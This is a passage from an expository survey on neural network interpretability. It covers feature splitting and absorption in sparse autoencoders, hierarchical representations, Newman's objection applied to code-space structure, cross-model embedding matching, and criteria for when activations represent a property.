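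Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first and found that many of those directions were sums of a few others. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. The second SAE found these pieces from the directions alone, and they were named afterwards. Since neither the larger dictionaries nor the second SAE produced a final list of features, they suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task or looking for the basic units with another method.

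## In what sense is the learned structure hierarchical?

Larger dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones, and Elman's codes clustered into a tree. Both results make it natural to call what networks learn a hierarchy, but people use that word for three claims: that later layers build their features from those of earlier layers, that the codes within one layer arrange general and specific concepts in a regular way, and that the latents of a sparse autoencoder form a tree. Any of these could be true without the others.

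### Edges, parts and objects

The claim about layers comes mainly from vision. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), Lee, Grosse and colleagues trained a network on unlabeled photographs, one layer at a time. The first layer learned edges. When they trained the next two layers on pictures of a single kind of object, such as faces, the second layer learned parts and the third combined the parts into whole objects.

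In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found a similar order in a network trained to classify photographs. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it most and traced the activation back to the pixels responsible. Units in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, those in the third to textures, and those in the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Many units in the fifth layer responded to whole objects in various poses.

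Pictures like these show what units respond to at each depth, but not how they come to do so. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give better evidence in *Zoom In*, where they read the weights of a car detector in InceptionV1. The detector takes input from window, car body and wheel detectors in the previous layer. Its weights on windows are positive in the upper part of its field of view and negative in the lower part, and its weights on wheels are the reverse. It therefore responds most strongly to windows above wheels.

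A network can classify many images without assembling anything like this. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network, about 22 per cent. The classifier in Brendel and Bethge's *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019) processed patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and added up the evidence, ignoring where the patches were. It could not use the fact that a large car's windows are above its wheels, yet its top five guesses included the right answer for 87.6 per cent of images.

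Skip connections, which create a running total like a transformer's residual stream, also make it harder to equate a layer's number with a level. Two steps give

h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h)).

The second step receives the original h as well as the first step's output, so it may build on that output or depend little on it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted individual steps from a 110-layer residual network trained to classify images. Most deletions barely changed its error, whereas deleting a layer from a network without skip connections reduced that network's accuracy to chance.

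In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers of language models or swapped neighbouring ones. Except when the change involved the first layers, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. This suggests that not every layer depends on finished features from the one just before it, since swapping two layers should then do much more damage. Lad and colleagues propose four broad, overlapping stages, which run from combining tokens into words to sharpening the final prediction.

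Some computations can still depend on the order of the layers. In the bracket example from the four-layer language model, attention in one layer supplied information that a query in the next layer used. So some later features are built from earlier ones, but a feature's depth alone is weak evidence of how general or abstract it is.

### Why broad distinctions come first

The trees that Elman found were in the codes of a single layer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain how such a tree can arise, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. It receives an item such as a canary and predicts the item's properties through one hidden layer, with no bend in either layer:

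ŷ = W₂W₁x.

Without a bend, the hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change the order in which the network learns.

Consider two animals and two plants, based on their example, with one property for each node of the family tree:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
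| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A *singular value decomposition* writes this table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast among the items with a set of properties, and its singular value s measures its strength. We can find these values by counting shared properties. Every item has three properties, shares two with its closest relative, and one with each of the others. For the pattern common to all four items, s² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, the last two terms change sign, so s² = 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon, s² = 3 − 2 = 1, and the same holds for oak against rose. The singular values are therefore 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

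Saxe and colleagues show that if the weights start out small, the network learns each pattern separately. The strength a that the network has given to a pattern so far grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. In a network with a single table of weights, the corresponding rule is τ db/dt = s − b. The difference is the factor a. With a hidden layer, the gradient for each table of weights is multiplied by the other table, so a pattern grows in proportion to the strength it already has. As with compound interest, a modest difference in s then leads to a large difference in timing.

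This table gives the time each pattern takes to come within 0.001 of its final strength, starting from 0.001:

| Pattern | s | With a hidden layer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four items | 2.65 | 3.0τ | 7.9τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |

At time 3τ, the network with a hidden layer has learned 95 per cent of the distinction between animals and plants but only 29 per cent of the one between the canary and the salmon. Its prediction for "salmon flies" is therefore 0.34, although no example supported it, and later falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to young children's belief that worms have bones. They prove that the network without a hidden layer never makes such mistakes.

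The hidden-layer codes still reflect the tree after training. The canary and the salmon are 1.41 apart, while the canary and the oak are 1.65 apart, so clustering would join the two animals first. The axes remain arbitrary because the theory determines the codes only up to a rotation.

The hierarchy in this example comes from the table of properties. When Saxe and colleagues apply the same mathematics to data with other structures, the codes take on those structures. Even when the data form a tree, the network doesn't always learn broad distinctions first. Suppose there are eight items, and birds have less in common with fish than with trees. The split between birds and fish then has a larger singular value than the split between animals and plants, so the network learns it earlier.

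The theory also predicts which categories a network will learn at all. Suppose that a category has K_o objects and K_f properties in a world of N_o objects and N_f properties. Its properties occur with probability p in its own objects and q elsewhere. The network can learn the category only if

((p − q)² / q(1 − q)) · K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f) > 1.

When the first factor is 1, a category of 40 objects and 40 properties in a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 properties scores 1.26, which just passes. A category with 30 of each scores 0.71, and noise hides it completely.

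These results are exact only for linear networks, but Saxe and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which nonlinear networks also separated animals from plants before separating birds from fish. For language models, the closest counterpart to a table of properties is the record of which words occur together. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the models' arrangement of concepts to this record.

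### From "animal" to "mammal"

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific arrangement. The step from the vector for "animal" to the vector for "mammal" should be at right angles to the "animal" vector. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). Moving from "mammal" to "bird" then changes the kind of animal without changing how strongly the vector represents "animal".

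They tested this on the output vectors of Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Angles depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, so they first used the model's vocabulary to derive a rule for measuring angles. Under that rule, the vector from a parent concept to its child was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector.

However, unrelated vectors can pass this test too. In 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in size. If p is the average of 100 such vectors of length 1, and c is the average of any 20 of them, then p·p and c·p are both about 1/100, so (c − p)·p is about zero. The step from the "parent" p to the "child" c is therefore nearly perpendicular to p, even though the 20 vectors have nothing in common. Park and colleagues' estimates are more refined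 than plain averages, but they also come from nested sets of words.

Perpendicular steps alone can't distinguish a real hierarchy from an arbitrary one, so a better test uses words left out when estimating a group's vector. A mammal left out of the estimate should still score highly along the "mammal" vector, whereas a member of a random group left out in the same way should score about zero along that group's vector.

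*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also handles only concepts that are single tokens, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The paper instead looks for linear representations of hierarchies in the model's intermediate layers, where it can include names that span several tokens.

### A latent that misses "short"

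Sparse autoencoders can represent hierarchies in ways that mislead people reading their latents. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary might replace a latent for mathematics with one for algebra and another for geometry. In *feature absorption*, which is less obvious, a general latent still seems to track its concept but stays off in certain cases, where a more specific latent represents that concept instead.

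*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which gave absorption its name, calls one feature the parent of another if it is always active when the other is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of the feature for the word "short". Suppose the parent and child have perpendicular directions p and c, each of length 1, so the activation for "short" is p + c. A dictionary with a latent for each direction rebuilds this activation with both latents active at 1. But if the child's latent points along p + c instead, it can rebuild the activation alone, at a value of about 1.41, and the parent's latent can stay off.

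The arithmetic is the same as for the red square in the last section, but here the saving has no drawback. A dictionary with a latent for red squares still needs latents for red and for square, because each also occurs without the other. The child never occurs without its parent, so no input needs a latent for c alone. Reading p minus c gives 1 for other words that start with S and 0 for "short", which is enough to turn off the parent latent when the child is present.

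Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features and four latents. The parent feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs, and the other three, including its child, on 5 per cent each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the child could occur only with its parent, the SAE absorbed the parent's direction into the child's latent but left the two unrelated features intact. Absorption lowers the average number of active latents for this parent and child from 0.30 to 0.25 per input without making the reconstruction less accurate.

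To look for the same effect in language models, they chose a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, to read the letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B. They then compared the probe with the best-matching latent for each letter in a large public collection of SAEs. No SAE matched the probe, and the sparser ones tended to have latents that were usually right when active but missed many words.

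Latent 6510 is a good detector of words that start with S, but it does not respond to "short". Instead, "short" activates latent 1085, which also responds to "SHORT". The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the words it detects, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

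This extra component affects the model's answers. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect of any latent. After they took the probe's direction out of that latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

Splitting can be less of a problem than absorption. In another SAE, one latent identified lower-case words starting with L and another identified capitalized ones, so together they still covered words that start with L. Absorption can be missed because examples of latent 6510's activity all fit the label "starts with S". Its exceptions appear only if someone also checks words on which it should be active.

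Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the letter's main latents all missed. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that meet these criteria. It rose with larger dictionaries and with fewer active latents. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma and some they trained themselves on Qwen and Llama models. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it misses cases where the parent latents still respond weakly or where several latents absorb a feature together. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

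*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for almost the opposite result, in which a dictionary represents several children, such as apple, banana and pear, by a single shared direction for fruit and loses the differences between them. Suppose k children are active, each consisting of the shared direction plus its own component of length α, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ. Representing the children separately gives a loss of λk. Using only the parent gives a loss of λ + α²k, where the second term is the reconstruction error. The parent alone therefore gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.31 with five. Because the two senses differ, the rate of absorption in one can't be inferred from the rate in the other.

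### Making the parent latent respond

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), address absorption by training nested dictionaries. A small first group of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, and so must each larger group, which includes the one before it, up to the full dictionary. Suppose the first group has a latent for p but none for c. When the activation is p + c, the first group's squared error is 2 if the parent latent stays off and 1 if it responds. The training loss therefore penalizes the parent latent for staying off, even if a latent in a later group could make up the difference.

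*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary dictionary but adds a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. The usual sparsity terms are computed on one input at a time, so they always favour one active latent over two. For each latent, the new penalty finds the nearest neighbour in direction, adds the lengths of the two latents' activation vectors over the batch, and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between their directions.

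The toy model shows how this changes the preference. In a batch of 100 inputs, 20 contain the parent alone and five contain the parent and child. The table compares separate latents with absorption:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all activations | 30 | 27.1 |
| Length of the parent latent's list | 5 | 4.47 |
| Length of the child latent's list | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 7.24 | 7.63 |
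| After multiplying by the squared cosine | 0 | 3.82 |

The usual sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the first row, favours absorption, while the new penalty favours separate latents. Jin and colleagues prove a version of this under a condition that held for 88.1 per cent of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. Because the new penalty acts on latents with similar directions, it could also suppress distinct features whose directions are similar.

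They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Their penalty reduced splitting and absorption compared with both the same SAE without it and OrtSAE, which only pushes directions apart. Reconstruction stayed as good. Matryoshka SAEs had even less splitting and absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns each child latent to a parent and switches the child off whenever the parent is off, so a child can't be active in place of its parent. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels also have to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. During training, the method moves inactive children to parents that are often active or poorly reconstructed.

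On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations more accurately. They also had many more latents that were never active, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

More generally, they warn that the usual test for identifying parents can give misleading results. The test counts one latent as the parent of another if it is nearly always active when the other is. By this test, a latent that had no recognisable meaning and was active on 20 per cent of all tokens was the parent of many unrelated latents. Another latent responded to times and dates such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children had similar meanings, but a third responded to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The third counted as a child because the parent was also very weakly active on those words.

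Cao and colleagues therefore add a second test. They train a probe to recognise the inputs that activate the child, then check whether the parent and child both point in a direction similar to the probe's. The political latent fails this test because its supposed parent points in a different direction from the probe. Tree SAEs had more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs did, but some of the pairs in their trees still failed.

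### Whose tree is it?

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) argues that when a latent for mathematics splits into latents for algebra and geometry, this is not evidence that the network lacks a general feature for mathematics. He studied dictionaries that are optimal under the usual objective of accurate reconstruction with a sparsity penalty, and found that no latent in them can be active only when another latent is active.

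For two latents, the condition uses activations shifted to have a mean of zero and scaled to have a minimum of −1. If θ is the angle between the latents' directions, −cos θ must lie within the range that one latent covers on inputs where the other is off. An independent latent that is either on or off, and on for 5 per cent of inputs, ranges from −1 to 19, so any angle is possible. But when a parent is off, its child is also off and stays at −1. This requires cos θ = 1, so the parent and child would have to point in the same direction and could not be separate latents.

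An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that is active only when "dog" is. It can drop "dog" and have a latent for each breed, which is splitting, or keep "dog" for dogs that have no latent of their own, which is absorption. Either way, the latents become mutually exclusive, which the condition allows.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations of his conditions. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on French text, German text or computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so often that it was active whenever a more specific grammatical latent was. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to an ideal dictionary, not to every kind of encoder.

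The same reasoning explains why splitting doesn't stop at some natural level. If two latents are active on an input, a new latent pointing at that input can rebuild it with a smaller total activation. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every input, so finer categories in a larger SAE don't show that the network has them. With VPD, by contrast, the number of parts in use stayed almost steady. Splitting also can't always separate a child from the rest of its parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that no combination of ReLU latents can isolate a concept if some other input lies between the concept's examples.

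None of this shows that networks have general features above the specific ones. Matryoshka and Tree SAEs reward or impose a hierarchy, so finding one in their latents is not independent evidence. Interventions on the network give better evidence, but the results so far are ambiguous. When Zhang and colleagues added the shared direction of a family of words to the activations of Pythia-160M, the model's score for the parent category rose. Reversing the direction lowered the score, and random directions had less effect. But adding the direction of a single child raised the parent category's score by the same median amount.

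## Does structure alone settle what a feature means?

The distances between codes reveal groups, circles and trees, but people have supplied the names. An argument from 1928 suggests that someone who knew every distance in a code space, but had never seen an input, couldn't work out which point stands for a salmon and which for an oak. Recent experiments have nevertheless got further without labels than that argument might lead us to expect.

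### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people know only the structure of the world beyond their own experience. In his view, they can't know what the causes of musical notes are like in themselves, but they can infer that these causes form a series corresponding to pitch. The mathematician Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this leaves people knowing almost nothing about that world.

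Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that any two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example is a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. The map has the same structure as the group, even though people are nothing like dots and acquaintance is nothing like a line.

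Suppose we know only that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure. Newman pointed out that this is true of every collection of the right size. For example, suppose four people stand in a ring and each knows only the two next to them. We can pair these people, in any order, with any four objects, such as a spoon, a brick, a planet and a shoe, and call two objects related if their partners know each other. The objects now have the structure of the ring, so learning that some relation gives them this structure tells us only that there are four of them. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that this is a problem for Russell because knowledge of the external world should require discovery, but the claim that such a relation exists follows from logic once someone has counted the members.

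Newman argued that excluding contrived relations like this one would not help, because once the objects have names, it is easy to find a genuine relation that produces the same pattern, such as having names from different alphabets. That relation is trivial, but he saw no way to call one relation more important than another if we know only which objects each one connects.

Newman himself limited the objection by accepting that a claim about structure is informative if it concerns a definite relation. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) makes a related distinction between two readings of Russell. On one reading, we know only how many objects there are, while on the other, our knowledge picks out a particular structure and is far from trivial.

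We can calculate the distance between two codes in a code space, so it is a real discovery that the codes for Monday and Tuesday are close together. But distances alone don't settle what the codes stand for. Four codes mirror some relation among any four animals, whichever code we match to which animal. To say more, we have to specify the relation, such as how many properties the animals share, and that requires information from outside the network.

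### Squares and irregular shapes

Suppose that the codes for the four seasons form a square, in order, and we want to match the four names to the corners knowing only that neighbouring seasons should be closer together than opposite ones. There are 24 ways to assign the names. Sixteen put spring opposite summer or winter, so the distances rule those out. The other eight preserve every distance, with spring at any of the four corners and the remaining seasons following in either direction. The distances therefore settle which season is opposite spring, but not which corner is spring. Likewise, 14 of the 5,040 ways to assign the seven days of the week to evenly spaced points on a circle preserve all the distances.

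An irregular shape doesn't have this problem. The points (0, 0), (3, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 1) are separated by distances of 1, 2.24, 3, 3.16, 4.12 and 4.47. All six are different, so moving any name to another point would change at least one distance. If four labelled points elsewhere have the same six distances, the two sets can be matched in only one way, which gives each point exactly one name.

The irregular shape can be matched to the labelled set in only one way, but without that set we know no more about what its points mean than we do for the square. We can tell the points apart, for example by which of them has the nearest neighbour, but they could still be seasons, cities or chemical elements.

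### Translating between text models

A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole passage. Two embedding models usually give the same passage quite different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without receiving two vectors for the same text.

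They took two million passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and embedded one half with one model and the other half with another. vec2vec maps each vector into a shared space, and from there into the space of either model. Its training has four aims:

- Translated vectors should look like real ones. Separate networks, called discriminators, learn to spot the difference, and vec2vec learns to fool them. Other discriminators check that vectors from both models look alike in the shared space.
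- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should return unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model's space and back.
- The dot products between vectors should survive translation.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of new texts and checked whether each result was closer to the other model's vector for the same text than to its vector for any other text in the batch. Three of the five main models were built on the same language model, BERT, and their spaces were so similar that vectors matched correctly at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. The test is informative for pairs of models with different origins, where untranslated vectors almost never matched correctly. For these pairs, vec2vec produced correct matches for 82 to 100 per cent of texts from the original collection.

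The table gives some examples. The batches contained 8,192 texts, or 800 in the case of tweets.

| Translation | Original collection | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 95% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

If the embeddings formed a perfect square around the origin, vec2vec could rotate every vector by 90 degrees and meet all four aims while matching every text with the wrong partner. It can work only because real embeddings are arranged irregularly, and it needs many of them to learn that arrangement. With 10,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, translation from GTE to GTR succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, but with 50,000 it succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

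They then used the translations to identify what the texts were about. They embedded the names of 19 topics with the second model and found the topic closest to each translated tweet. When the two models had different origins, the closest topic was correct for 24 to 37 per cent of tweets. When the same model embedded both the tweets and the topics, it was correct for 24 to 34 per cent, so translation had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell much more for the medical records. The ten closest disease descriptions included a correct one for 9 to 36 per cent of the translated records, compared with 76 to 100 per cent when a single model embedded both the records and the descriptions.

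In this experiment, structure was enough to name the topics of tweets from an unlabelled space about as accurately as a single model could, although most of the names were wrong in both cases. All the names came from the second model, which can embed any text a person types in. The method also assumes that the two sets of training texts are alike. If one contained only recipes and the other only court rulings, the discriminators would reward a translation that turned recipes into rulings.

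### Matching pictures with words

Agreement between a vision model and a language model is more surprising than agreement between two text models, which learn from similar material. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether the distances among classes of images are enough to match each class with its name.

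They averaged a vision model's codes over the images in each class, and a language model's codes over several phrases for each class name. They then looked for the assignment π of names to image classes that minimises

Σ (X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j))²,

where X_ij is the distance between image classes i and j, and Y_π(i)π(j) is the distance between the names assigned to them. For ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough to check them all.

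Most of the vision models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or class labels, did best. The best assignment was correct for up to 80 per cent of the classes in one set of ten and, with a different language model, for every class in another set.

A nearly optimal fit can still name most of the classes wrong. In one comparison, random assignments had an average mismatch of 1.81, while the best assignment had a mismatch of 0.32 and named every class correctly. A fast approximate method reduced the mismatch to 0.55, about 85 per cent of the possible improvement, but named only 38 per cent of the classes correctly.

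For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues selected the groups of classes whose distances agreed best between the two models. Accuracy could be high for groups of up to about 40 classes but fell for larger ones. This shows that such groups exist, but selecting them required the correct pairs, so it doesn't show that someone could find them without labels.

Some of the agreement between image distances and caption distances doesn't come from learning. Even for raw pixels and vision networks with random weights, distances between images agreed better with distances between their correct captions than with distances between shuffled captions. Schnaus and colleagues suggest this is because related images often have similar colours, such as green landscapes behind animals. The agreement was weaker than for trained networks, but it means a small amount of shared structure is not evidence of a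 learned concept.

As a final test, they built a classifier without captions or class labels for the images. They sorted the images into ten clusters by their DINOv2 codes and matched the clusters with ten class names. The best version gave 51.1 per cent of the images the right name. Somebody still had to supply the list of names. If we computed the distances between the names and then replaced each name with a serial number, the match would be just as accurate, but we would learn only that a cluster goes with number 7, not that it shows ships.

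Schnaus and colleagues say that arbitrary sets of concepts can't be matched this way with existing models. Symmetrical arrangements leave several equally good matches, and an abstract concept such as freedom of speech may have no counterpart among images.

### The dispute over state spaces

Philosophers were already debating in the 1990s whether a position in a network's activation space can fix meaning. Paul Churchland had proposed that neural networks represent similar meanings with nearby activation vectors. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view state-space semantics and objected that it assumes what it is supposed to explain. On this view, two concepts are similar if they are close together in the same space, but two people or networks have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same thing for both. An axis for size isn't an axis for danger, even if the points have the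 same coordinates. The theory therefore needs an account of what the axes mean before it can explain what the points mean.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed that points in two networks' spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space, so nobody has to match the axes. They set out the proposal again in a longer article in 2000. To measure how far two networks agree, one runs the same inputs through both, calculates the distance between every pair of codes within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances.

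Suppose a network with two hidden units gives three inputs the codes (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and another network with three hidden units gives the same inputs the codes (1, 1, 1), (7, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 9). The distances between the codes are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, although the networks differ in the number, scale and meaning of their axes.

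Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received measurements of the light from each sample in different formats, which the paper compares to the sense organs of different species. One format had 12 decimal numbers and another had 96 binary digits. Networks with the same format but different random starts had correlations above 0.87. Across three of the four formats, correlations were still above 0.8. Networks given the fourth format, which was only a serial number for each sample, agreed less well with the others. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another.

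These figures show that networks with different axes can be compared, but a high correlation can hide large differences. All the networks had learned the same five categories, so samples of one colour should be close together in each of them. Suppose two networks each place all the samples of a colour at a single point. Let the distances between the five points average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and be unrelated between the two networks. A fifth of all pairs of samples then have distance zero in both networks. This alone gives a correlation of about 0.83, even though knowing which colours are closest together in one network wouldn't help predict which are closest in the other.

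The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) later proposed a similar approach in *Representational Similarity Analysis* for relating brain activity to computational models, where it is difficult to match individual units with measurement channels. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about the mechanism inside each system.

The method also depends on knowing which input produced each code. Without that information, the proposal that equal distances mean equal content fails. One network might arrange the seasons in a square, and another might do the same with the points of the compass. Every corner of a square has the same distances to the other corners, so spring would have the same content as north, and also as autumn. vec2vec shows that paired inputs are often unnecessary for large, irregular spaces. This weakens Fodor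 and Lepore's objection insofar as it concerns comparing spaces, but it doesn't explain how either space comes to be about anything.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also argued that similar content can't replace identical content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that gave "dead" a range of similar meanings would get the truth of many sentences wrong. Any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without the tiger, but part of a mind's function is to notice the difference.

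The same is true of distances between codes. Let "key" be (3, 0), "keys" (3, 0.2) and "dog" (0, 0). "Keys" is 15 times closer to "key" than "dog" is. But if a later unit has weights 0 and 20, it receives 0 from both "key" and "dog", and 4 from "keys". The distances therefore don't show what this unit responds to, and finding that out requires the weights it applies to the code.

### Information, use and error

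Other accounts of meaning add conditions about the world and about the rest of the network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
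- *Misrepresentation*: it must be possible for the activations to be wrong about the property.

The last criterion separates representing something from merely indicating it. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever one can learn from something's causal history, which makes it always true, whereas a representation can be false.

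A unit's response can be wrong only relative to some standard. A unit that responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces carries information about the two groups together. Its response to a face-like object is an error only if we assume that the unit should detect faces. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that such a standard can come from a task or from a restriction on how later processing can read the code. For instance, if later processing can read only linear directions, even the best possible readout will sometimes get the property it is meant to detect wrong.

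*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a small network that compares its inputs. One variable in the network tracks whether two inputs are the same, for example whether two faces have the same expression, and the output depends on that variable. If the network treats two different expressions as the same, this error can help explain why its answer is wrong.

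Consider how the criteria would apply to a feature in a language model that seems to track plural subjects. Let p be the feature's activation just before the verb, and suppose that later weights set the score of "are" minus the score of "is" to 3p − 3. The values of p in this table are invented, and the last column follows from them:

| Start of sentence | Subject | p | Share of "are" against "is" |
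|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | plural | 2.0 | 95% |
| The keys to the cabinet | plural | 1.8 | 92% |
| The key to the cabinet | singular | 0.0 | 5% |
| The key to the cabinets | singular | 1.4 | 77% |

The feature meets the information criterion because p tends to be higher for plural subjects. Testing only short sentences such as "The keys are here", in which the subject is also the nearest noun, can overstate this link. The second and fourth sentences help distinguish whether p follows the number of the subject or that of the nearest noun.

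Later layers could ignore the information in p, but setting p to 2.0 in "The key to the cabinet" raises the share of "are" from 5 to 95 per cent, so they do use it. Intervening like this is also the usual way to check whether a real network uses a feature. The weights alone would not reveal that the feature has anything to do with plurals. Someone who had the whole network, but with serial numbers in place of words, would find that p raises the score of one numbered token and lowers that of another. This structure would be more detailed than a list of distances, but Newman's objection would still apply. "Plural" is a reasonable name only because people know the network's input and output words and can tell which sentences have plural subjects.

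The feature may misrepresent the fourth sentence. The subject is singular, but p is 1.4 and the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". If setting p to zero lowers the share for "are" to 5 per cent, the error in the feature explains the wrong verb.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees with parts of this scheme. It argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because this makes claims less general. For example, if the model also used p to choose between "it" and "they" in the next sentence, we would have to show separately that p represents number for that task, even though it is the same feature.

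Even with all three criteria, the name may remain uncertain. "Some noun so far is plural" fits all four rows of the table. On that reading, p is correct for "The key to the cabinets", and the mistake is in the later weights, which treat any plural noun as the subject. This reading and "the subject is plural" predict the same verbs in these sentences, so choosing between them takes more examples. If p stays near zero for most singular subjects followed by a plural noun, "the subject is plural" is the better name, and the feature is sometimes wrong. If p rises after every plural noun, "plural noun" is the better name, and verb agreement is only one of the things the model uses it for.

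## How is a feature given a name, and what does a good score prove?

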